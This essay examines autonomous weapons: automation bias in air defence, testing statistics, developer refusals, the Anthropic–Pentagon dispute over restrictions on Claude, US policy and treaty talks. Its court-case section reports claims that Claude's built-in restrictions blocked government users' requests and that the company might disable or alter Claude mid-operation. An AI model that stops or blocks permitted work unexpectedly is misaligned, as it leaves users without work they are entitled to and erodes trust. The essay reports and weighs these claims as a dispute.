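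The military cases show signs of this. When the Vincennes findings leaked, blame fell on the operators rather than on Aegis, as the title of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* suggests. After the F/A-18 shooting, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had ordered the launchers to "ready", for failing to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted, so the officer was apparently not reprimanded.

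A more recent case is harder to judge. In December 2024, the crew of the American cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy jet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, mistaking both for enemy missiles. Both airmen in the downed jet ejected and survived. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification system had failed and that the sailors on watch did not know. The Navy found the same software problem across its fleet and has spent more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis. Its investigators still held the captain responsible because he could have understood and reduced the risks.

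That may be fair to a captain, who has authority over the ship's training and repairs, but it would be much less fair to a junior operator who had inherited a faulty screen. Militaries also do not always blame the operator. Nobody faced discipline over the Tornado, and Rogers later received a medal for his service. Elish's point is still a warning about any rule that only requires a human to approve each strike, because an army could satisfy the rule by hiring someone to take the blame.

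### What would help

Hawley wants crews to train on difficult, ambiguous cases until they learn when not to trust the system. After 2003, the Army added training scenarios similar to the two shootings and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But it did not make the courses much longer, and it still moved people to other jobs before they became expert. As of 2017, similar mistakes still happened in tests when events departed from the script.

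*Better screens* are a cheaper remedy. After the Vincennes shootdown, the investigators suggested showing altitude on the large displays, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggested marking aircraft as "ascending" or "descending". Either change might have exposed the mistake. A good interface would also show operators evidence against the computer's conclusion and tell them when an identification system has stopped working. The officer in the F/A-18 case needed a warning that setting the system to "ready" would make it fire.

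Workload limits would matter most for systems that recommend targets. If software proposes 100 targets a day and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all takes almost 17 hours. One officer on an eight-hour shift can properly check only about half, so an army with one officer must either leave the other targets alone or check less carefully. A cap on how many targets each officer may approve would make that choice explicit.

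Time is hardest to provide in air defence. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but if the missile had been real, waiting could have killed the Patriot crew. After the second Patriot shooting, the US Air Force forbade the batteries to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley thinks this effectively took them out of the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. He accepts that a mass missile attack calls for a high level of automation. Armies can prepare for such attacks by giving returning aircraft safe corridors and narrowing the criteria for a threat, which leaves operators fewer difficult decisions. An officer approving a strike on someone's home rarely faces such a deadline, so an army could usually allow an hour instead of 20 seconds.

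An army can also measure how much its operators help by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many they catch. Suppose software wrongly flags 2% of civilian vehicles. The records would show a human in the loop in either case, but an operator who catches nine errors in ten reduces that rate to 0.2%, while one who catches one in ten reduces it only to 1.8%.

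## Legal review, testing and refusal during development

Lawyers and testers should start work while the weapon is still a design or a few prototypes and is cheap to change, because a ministry that already owns 10,000 drones has a strong motive to find them acceptable. An army can measure how well its operators catch errors only later, once they have a weapon to practise with.

### The weapons review

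Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state must do its own review, so a country that imports a drone can't rely on the exporting country's review. The two countries may have joined different treaties and may plan to use the drone in different places. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires similar reviews, separate from the approval that senior Pentagon officials must give to some autonomous weapons.

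Reviewers check whether a treaty bans this kind of weapon, as one bans blinding lasers. They also ask whether it causes needless suffering or severe and lasting damage to the environment, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective and limit its effects. For an autonomous drone, the hardest question is usually whether users can direct it at a military objective, because the answer depends on where the drone flies as well as on its software. Reviewers can therefore approve a drone on conditions, for example only against tracked vehicles, away from towns and for 20 minutes at a time, but a commander still has to judge each mission.

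Most review results stay secret. The protocol does not require states to publish them, and a report that a drone ignores tanks covered in wet branches would show an enemy how to hide its tanks. Manufacturers also want to protect their designs. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether a review was thorough, or whether it took place at all, and the state that conducts the review is usually the one that wants the weapon. Governments could reveal more without helping an enemy. Britain has published a description of its procedure, and governments could also publish how many weapons they reviewed each year and how many they rejected or restricted.

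Software updates make it unclear when a weapon counts as new and needs another legal review. A better battery hardly calls for a full review, while an update that lets an anti-tank drone attack pickup trucks surely does. Cases in between are harder, such as retraining a drone on pictures of snow so that it works better in winter. The retraining may also change how the drone classifies vehicles in rain, and nobody can find this out by reading the code. A sensible rule would be to repeat the tests after any change to the software that recognises targets, and to repeat the legal review if the results or the intended use have changed.

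The Pentagon already tests each new version of some language models before approving it. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this process for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. An installed model does not change, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software, so each new version is a new model. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies give each one realistic prompts and compare its responses with set baselines and human responses.

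A weapon that keeps learning in the field would have no fixed version to test. Lundgren and Wood think armies almost certainly could not give such weapons the testing required for permissible use.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose the reviewers require that a drone attack a wrong target in fewer than 1 in 1,000 missions. If its true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the drone is better than this, testers need enough flawless trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

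0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show that a weapon's failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. The number of trials required is roughly 3 divided by the maximum acceptable failure rate, so a limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials. A hundred trials without a failure show only that the rate is probably below 3%.

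Even a weapon that is more reliable than required will often fail this test. A drone that fails once in 2,000 missions has half the failure rate the reviewers allow, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. If it fails once, the testers need about 4,700 trials in total, with no second failure. The manufacturer will be tempted to fix the fault and continue the count. But the repaired drone runs different software, so the earlier successes may not apply to it.

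The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers fly 100 missions at each of 30 sites, and all the missions at a site succeed or fail together because the scenery is the same, they have 30 independent trials, not 3,000. Thirty successes show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

A drone can pass its trials and still be too unreliable in bad weather. Suppose 300 of the 3,000 trials take place in rain, and the drone never fails when it is dry but fails once in 200 missions when it is wet. It has a 22% chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If an army then used it in rain, it would fail five times as often as the reviewers had allowed. To be confident about rain, testers need 3,000 trials in rain, and to be confident about four kinds of weather in each of five landscapes, they would need 60,000. Few armies will do this with real aircraft, even if the drones carry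 no explosives and survive to fly again. It is more realistic to test thoroughly in a few conditions and forbid the drone's use in the rest.

### Simulations and thinking opponents

A computer can run 60,000 simulated missions overnight. Testers can include events too rare or dangerous to stage, such as a school bus breaking down beside a tank, and can rerun the same scenes after every update to see what has changed.

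However, 3,000 simulated successes give confidence only about missions in the simulator. If its programmers drew all their lorries clean, the results don't show how the drone would handle muddy ones. Testers can fly some of the same scenes with a real drone and compare the results. If they agree closely, that is a good reason to trust the simulator for similar scenes.

Random trials also leave out enemies who try to evade the system. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a system to detect people by having a group of Marines walk around in front of it. On the seventh day the Marines tried to approach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree.

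Trials like this reveal weaknesses that thousands of ordinary trials would miss, but they do not produce a failure rate. An enemy who discovers that cardboard boxes work will use them every time, so a failure that happened once in 1,000 trials could happen in most attacks. The result also depends on how inventive the opponents are. Soldiers who play the enemy for a week have less time and less at stake than real enemies, and an office that wants the weapon to pass may not choose its most inventive Marines. An enemy might also try to make the drone hit civilians, perhaps by parking a decoy beside a hospital, and testers who only check whether real targets can hide will miss this.

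### What developers owe

Reviewers and commanders depend on what the engineers tell them. The engineers chose the training images and saw which early tests went badly, so they owe their customer an honest account of what the weapon gets wrong.

Whether developers share responsibility for the use of a weapon that works properly is more controversial. It seems to depend on how foreseeable the use is and how closely their work is tied to it. An engineer who designs a cheap general-purpose computer can hardly be held responsible for every drone that uses one. If Ukrainian officials are right about the code they found in Zaporizhzhia, whoever trained it to recognise propane tanks had a much better idea of how it would be used.

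Companies that make general AI models are somewhere between these cases. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, quote Scharre's comparison of AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine, which have many uses. But a power company does not negotiate with each customer over how the electricity will be used, whereas an AI company negotiating a contract with a defence ministry can ask what its model will do. If the ministry answers that the model will choose whom to kill, the company can no longer call that use unforeseeable.

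The main argument against refusal is that elected governments should decide how a country fights. Voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company, and it would be alarming if a few executives could stop a military operation they disliked. This is a good argument against letting a company control what an army does, but a much weaker one for requiring the company to help. Where execution is lawful, a doctor who refuses to give the injection does not overrule the courts. The argument also gives an engineer in a dictatorship no reason to help, since voters there cannot remove the government.

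### Google withdraws its pledge

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Google said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

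On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Two of its executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that "democracies should lead in AI development". They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to build AI to support national security. In its new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but it does not rule out any particular weapon.

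Manyika and Hassabis cited competition from rivals, and did not argue that AI had become reliable enough for weapons. A more dangerous world could be a reason to reconsider the pledge if Google made it because it expected weapons work to do more harm than good. But if Google thought building such weapons was wrong, it is hard to see how competition made it right. Dropping the pledge does not show that Google has built an autonomous weapon, but *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records, obtained through a lawsuit, of a close relationship between the military and Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

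### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic is on that list even though it never opposed all military work. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

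In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company's leaders that their concerns were "understandable", but gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

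In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive refused to support weapons that take people "out of the loop entirely", but called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy (Amodei, 2026). He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. He also said Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

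Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to phone for permission whenever it needed an exception to the restrictions. If that is accurate, the complaint about a veto was partly fair, because an army cannot plan an operation that depends on a company answering the phone. But Anthropic could not enforce its terms through the software, because it could not reach, alter or switch off a model on the Pentagon's systems, or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do.

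On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract: "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The law in her case concerned the risk that an adversary might sabotage a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism, and blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors.

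On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to refusals that developers train into a model, not to contract clauses, which cannot make software stop during an operation.

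On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panel decisions that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. By June, the Pentagon was already testing models from Google, OpenAI and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, it was about to move the last of its classified AI work off Claude, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

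Neither court had to decide whether autonomous weapons are acceptable, and no one disputed that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. Even Thayer (2026), who sides with the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The dispute is over how heavily the Pentagon may penalise a company for refusing. Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars, and warned in its request for a rehearing that other companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the argument). Such penalties could also make weapons less safe, because a company that fears them may keep quiet about its product's weaknesses.

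### Not yet, or never

Amodei refused to supply Claude for mass domestic surveillance, which he called incompatible with democratic values. A more accurate model would not remove that objection and might make the surveillance worse. He refused to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons because the best AI models were "simply not reliable enough" and proper safeguards for using such weapons did not exist, both of which could change.

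A company that refuses a use because its system is unreliable should state what standard the system must meet before it would agree. Amodei's statement contains no failure rate or list of safeguards, so it is hard to know when Anthropic would agree. The Pentagon could have asked for an acceptable failure rate and then run trials to test for it, but according to Amodei, it did not take up his offer of joint research. Reliability would also need to be reassessed for each new model.

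The two sides agreed more than they admitted about how unpredictable the models are. At a hearing in May, the two judges who later ruled for the Pentagon suggested that Claude's unpredictability helped justify treating it as a risk, and one called it "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The government conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier than any other model of this kind, so if unpredictability is a good reason to keep Claude away from weapons, it applies equally to its replacements.

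A refusal based on principle is, in theory, harder to overturn than one based on reliability, because no test result will persuade someone who believes that a machine should never decide to kill. In practice, it lasts only as long as the people in charge want it to. Google's pledge had no exception for reliable weapons, but the company deleted it after less than seven years. Employees can keep objecting after their employers stop, and some from Google and OpenAI filed a brief in support of Anthropic, but when an engineer resigns over a weapon, the employer usually keeps the code.

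## Government rules on human judgement and the talks on a treaty

Google didn't need anyone's permission to delete its pledge. A defence minister can change a ministry's policy almost as easily, but changing a law takes a vote, and a state usually has to give months of notice before leaving a treaty. The United States has the best-known policy on autonomous weapons, Congress has been considering a law, and a treaty is still years away at best.

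### The American directive

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and replaced in January 2023. Its central rule is that weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the surroundings.

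The rule requires judgement about the use of force, but not necessarily about each target. A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where to send a drone and what it should look for. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", or else to stop or ask an operator before continuing. This rule would stop a drone that strays into the next valley, but it would not prevent the 12-hour hunt for army vehicles around a town, because the commander intended the hunt to last that long. The law of war might forbid that mission, but the directive sets no maximum of its own.

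Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. Before development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research, and tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the expected surroundings requires a new review. As of June 2026 the under secretary for research was Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic.

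Four groups of weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously
- supervised weapons that protect bases, ships or vehicles with people in them from sudden or massed attacks, and that fire only at objects
- supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again by firing only at objects
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force on objects, for example by disabling a drone's electronics

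The Phalanx belongs to the second group. These exemptions are mostly sensible, since the autonomous weapons they cover don't target people. The first exemption is the easiest to abuse. If the Pentagon classes a drone swarm as semi-autonomous because an operator picked a tank formation as its target, no senior official has to consider what the swarm will do once the tanks scatter.

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable parts of Congress's defence act for 2026.

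Michael Horowitz, who ran the office responsible for the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A drone that finds and attacks people could be allowed if it tested well and the officials approved it. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the risks.

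Just Security reads the directive as meaning that the US does not currently authorise fully autonomous offensive weapons, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. The text doesn't seem to support that reading, since it describes how officials may approve such weapons. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons went through the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have approved any.

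### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. By early December there was no public sign of a new version, so the January 2023 text is the latest known version, and nobody outside the government can say what an update would change.

The White House's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI, which suggests a quicker review. But it also requires every AI system they adopt to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor the system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". Read strictly, this makes the memorandum stricter on drones without a radio link than the directive is. However, officials may well decide that testing a drone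 and correcting its software between flights meets this requirement.

Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to the hurry in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly-fire deaths among American troops and to civilian deaths in countries that host American bases. Those countries might then close the bases. An enemy could deliberately provoke this, perhaps by tricking a hastily fielded drone into attacking the host country's civilians. This risk gives even a government that cares only about its own military power a reason to test its weapons properly.

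### The Senate committee's text

Hegseth can change a Pentagon directive, but he could not change a law. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would write the directive's review process into law and say more about what human judgement requires. As Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes it, a weapon would have to:

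- allow human operators to supervise it
- include a way for them to intervene or end an attack
- have a fail-safe that lets them take manual control
- give them enough data to monitor it
- keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets

The bill would also set testing standards, create a central record of failures and near misses, and forbid using autonomy or AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

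Taken literally, the first four requirements would go well beyond the directive by ruling out weapons like the Harpy, which nobody can supervise after launch. The committee probably did not intend this, since it largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon could argue that a drone with a radio allows supervision, even when the enemy is jamming the radio.

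The record of near misses may be the most useful part, because it would begin to show how many bad shots operators prevent. However, the Pentagon's testing office would have to check that the weapons work as expected, and the administration has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

The committee sent its bill to the full Senate on 15 June as the U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026). The House Armed Services Committee had its own section on updating the policy for autonomous systems. The rules bind the Pentagon only if both chambers pass a version that includes them and the president signs it. That had not happened by 8 December, the date on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which did not yet have a bill number.

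### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants binding international rules on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it proposed that states prohibit two kinds and restrict all the others.

The first prohibition covers unpredictable weapons, whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and the second covers weapons that target people. For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC suggested four kinds of restriction. Armies would use them only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. They would limit how long, how widely and on what scale each weapon operates. They would not use the weapons where civilians are present. A person would also supervise each weapon and be able to intervene and deactivate it in time.

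In October 2023 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, jointly appealed to governments to negotiate a treaty by 2026. They called the autonomous targeting of people "a moral line that we must not cross".

The proposal and the American directive often give different answers. Neither document discusses most of the examples below, so the answers are inferences.

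| Weapon and use | US directive of 2023 | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx gun protecting a crewed ship from missiles | Allowed without senior review | Allowed with limits |
| Drone with no radio link, searching an empty plateau for radars for 20 minutes | Allowed if senior officials approve | Target, place and time acceptable, but nobody can intervene |
| The same type of drone hunting vehicles near a town for 12 hours | Needs senior approval, and no fixed limit rules it out | Not allowed |
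| Drone that seeks out enemy soldiers | Allowed if senior officials approve | Prohibited |
| Drone that keeps learning in flight | Needs senior approval, and would be hard to test | Prohibited if users cannot predict its effects |

The radar drone meets almost every condition in the proposal, and the commander knows a great deal about the plateau, but jamming makes supervision impossible in the places where armies most want such drones. If states required supervision everywhere, they would effectively ban the Harpy, which armies have used for decades. If they required it only where it was feasible, an army could claim that jamming made it infeasible almost anywhere. A sensible compromise might let an army do without supervision only if the search was short and no civilians were nearby.

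### What governments want

Campaigners count more than 120 states that support a binding treaty. Pakistan called for a ban as early as 2013, and Austria, Brazil, Mexico and the Philippines are among the most active supporters. Supporters argue that a machine should not decide to kill a person and that general rules leave too much room for dispute. They also want to act before armies depend on these weapons. Some have an extra motive, because a country that can't afford a large drone industry is more likely to be attacked with such weapons than to own them.

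The United States argues that international humanitarian law already covers every weapon, including future ones. It also argues that autonomy can help a weapon do what its commander intends, for example by steering a bomb more accurately, and that a broad ban could therefore lead to more civilian deaths. It prefers voluntary standards, which governments can revise as the technology changes. In 2023 it joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea in proposing draft articles that would prohibit only those autonomous weapons that could never be used lawfully, such as ones that cannot be aimed at a military objective. Existing law already forbids these weapons.

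*Russia* also considers existing law sufficient and sees no convincing reason for new limits. It has argued that machines may make fewer mistakes than operators and that each state should decide for itself how to keep its weapons under control. It accepts only the Geneva talks as a place to discuss the subject. Russia's test drones have attacked petrol stations, so it has an obvious interest in avoiding new rules. Its claim about mistakes could still be true of some weapons, but it has published no trials to support it.

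*China* said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. It defined them by five features: they are lethal, no human takes part at any stage of the mission, nobody can stop them once they have started, they kill indiscriminately, and they learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want a weapon like that. A drone that stops searching after 20 minutes, or whose software is frozen before launch, would escape the ban. China can therefore support the ban without giving up anything useful, as Britain could under its own narrow definition of autonomy in 2017. China later distinguished between "unacceptable" and "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which sounds like the Red Cross proposal, but it defined the unacceptable ones by the same five features.

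### The talks in Geneva and the votes in New York

Progress has been slow because the CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2019 the talks produced eleven guiding principles, one of which is that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. In 2021 Russia and others prevented agreement on a mandate to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 states asked the expert group to formulate "elements of an instrument" without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be.

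The group's main compromise was the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The US wanted "judgement" and most supporters of a treaty wanted "control", so the text included both, and "context-appropriate" let the amount vary. By itself, the phrase excludes no more than the Pentagon's "appropriate levels", because any army can say its level of control suited the context. The measures attached to it matter more. Drafts listed limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. These limits are close to the ICRC's restrictions but omit its ban on targeting people.

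In September 2026 the group agreed on its final report, which affirms the need for human judgement and control. This was a real concession from governments that had resisted the word "control". However, the report ties control to compliance with existing law, so a government that thinks a drone can lawfully kill a soldier in a wood without anyone watching can accept the wording and still keep such drones.

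The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, and it includes dozens of states that have not joined the CCW. It has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in each of these years:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Against |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For | Against |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against | Against |

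The first resolution asked Guterres to collect governments' views, and the second set up two days of consultations in New York. The third called on the Geneva group to finish its work with a view to future negotiations. None requires a state to give up a weapon. The votes show that a large majority of states wants rules, and that the United States had left that majority and sided with Russia by the end of 2025.

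On 21 November 2026 the states in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The experts have two years to write a text, but the states left open whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

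Postponing the decision on whether the text will be legally binding allowed the talks to continue, but it may make the text harder to write. A government can accept a strict rule if it expects the text to be voluntary, but will dispute the wording closely if it expects the text to be law, and the experts will not know which they are writing. If the talks fail, supporters could negotiate without the states that object, as happened with the 1997 convention on anti-personnel mines, or start talks in the General Assembly, as happened with the 2017 treaty on nuclear weapons.

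### Is existing law enough?

The Americans and Russians are right that existing law already applies to these weapons. Sending a drone to hunt vehicles near a town for 12 hours, knowing that it would probably hit civilians, would very likely be unlawful today. So would sending one to blow up a petrol station that had no military use and was full of customers. A new treaty would not make either attack more illegal, and a government willing to break the existing rules might break new ones too.

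Existing law does not settle whether a machine may target a soldier who is fighting. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions do not clearly forbid it if the weapon can recognise surrender and spares the wounded. People who think such a killing is wrong in itself therefore need a new rule to ban it. The objection that today's drones cannot recognise surrender gives less reason for a new rule, because existing law already forbids attacking people who have surrendered.

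Existing law is also very general. Lawyers still disagree, for example, about whether a commander can take all feasible precautions before launch. A treaty could settle this in one sentence, while courts could do so only gradually because few cases reach them.

When states banned anti-personnel mines, indiscriminate attacks were already unlawful, and an army could in principle have used mines lawfully by fencing and recording every minefield. Many armies did not, and governments decided that a ban would work better than asking each commander to be careful. The case for a similar ban on autonomous weapons that target people is good but less certain, because mines had injured civilians for decades before they were banned, while few attacks by these weapons have been confirmed. Supporters would answer that waiting for the same evidence would allow similar injuries to happen first.

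Precise rules can also forbid uses that endanger few civilians. A worldwide 20-minute limit on searches, for example, would stop a naval drone from waiting all night for a submarine in empty sea. A ban on targeting people would need fewer exceptions than a time limit, but its definition would still have to cover a drone programmed to attack pickup trucks because fighters ride in them.

### Could anyone check?

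Inspections before a war would prove little, because an army can remove the approval step from a drone's software in an evening.

Checking what armies did is more promising. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed in 2013 that armies record the human decision behind each strike. The record could include what the operator saw and when they approved the attack. The army would keep the record secret but give the treaty's inspectors a short code calculated from it. If a strike later looked suspicious, the army would hand over the record and inspectors would recalculate the code. If the two codes differed, inspectors would know that the record had been altered.

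Suppose 5% of an army's strikes had no operator's approval. If inspectors picked 60 strikes at random and could recognise a missing approval every time, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But an army that wanted to cheat would not submit those strikes for checking, or would have someone press a button after each one. Records of approval also can't show whether the person thought about the strike.

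Wreckage can provide other evidence, such as the code that Ukrainian officials say was on the drones in Zaporizhzhia. If such code listed human figures as targets, it would be good evidence that someone had broken a ban on targeting people. The Russians had not encrypted the memory of those drones, but an army trying to hide a violation presumably would.

A treaty can be worth having even if verification is imperfect. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, yet the United States, Russia and China all joined it, and no army is known to have used such lasers routinely. But the 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspectors either, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. Blinding lasers were easy to give up because they were not very useful to armies. Drones that cannot be jammed are very useful, so a government has more reason to cheat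 and to suspect that its rivals are cheating.

### A treaty without the main powers

The United States, Russia and China have also stayed out of the mine convention, but a treaty can achieve results without them. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped, most former producers gave them up, and the United States stopped exporting them even though it never joined.

A treaty on autonomous weapons could work in some of the same ways. Members could forbid their companies to build prohibited weapons or supply software for them. They could also refuse to let allies launch such weapons from their territory. Gallego worries about losing this kind of access. An American commander who plans to fight alongside twenty allies has a reason to avoid weapons they have all banned. The treaty would restrict supply less than the mine convention did, because a small Nvidia computer has thousands of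 peaceful uses and nobody is going to ban its sale.

A treaty on autonomous weapons would do very little for people attacked by a state that had not joined it. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine, and a treaty it had not signed would not have protected the people in Zaporizhzhia. The treaty could also put its members at a disadvantage. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the mine convention because they feared a Russian attack. Governments in the same position would be reluctant to give up autonomous drones, and might leave a treaty just when its limits began to matter.

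The defence needs of frontline states are a reason to choose a treaty's prohibitions carefully. A frontline state can accept a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and still defend itself with ones that shoot down drones or attack tanks. It would have much more trouble with a treaty that required an operator to approve every strike, even when the enemy was jamming its radios. A narrow ban would leave many dangerous uses regulated only by existing law, but more of the countries that expect to fight might keep to it.

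## Making weapons harmless when control is lost

A ban on some autonomous weapons would leave armies free to use others, and some of those would miss, get lost or find nothing to attack. A drone's pilot can notice that the mission no longer makes sense and bring the drone home. When nobody is watching, someone has to decide before launch how the mission will end without a strike. Otherwise the drone may search until its battery runs out and then come down wherever it is with a live warhead.

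Engineers can let commanders call the weapon off, set its mission to expire, or program it to fly home, disable itself or destroy itself. Each of these safeguards sometimes fails, so a well-designed drone would probably have several.

### Abort signals, time limits and return

An abort signal is the most flexible option, because a commander can send it for reasons that nobody foresaw, such as a ceasefire. But it needs a radio link, which the enemy may be jamming. An enemy who learned to imitate the signal could also call off every drone, so each drone has to check that the signal is genuine.

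A time limit needs only a clock. When the time is up, the software stops looking for targets, but the drone still has to land or crash somewhere.

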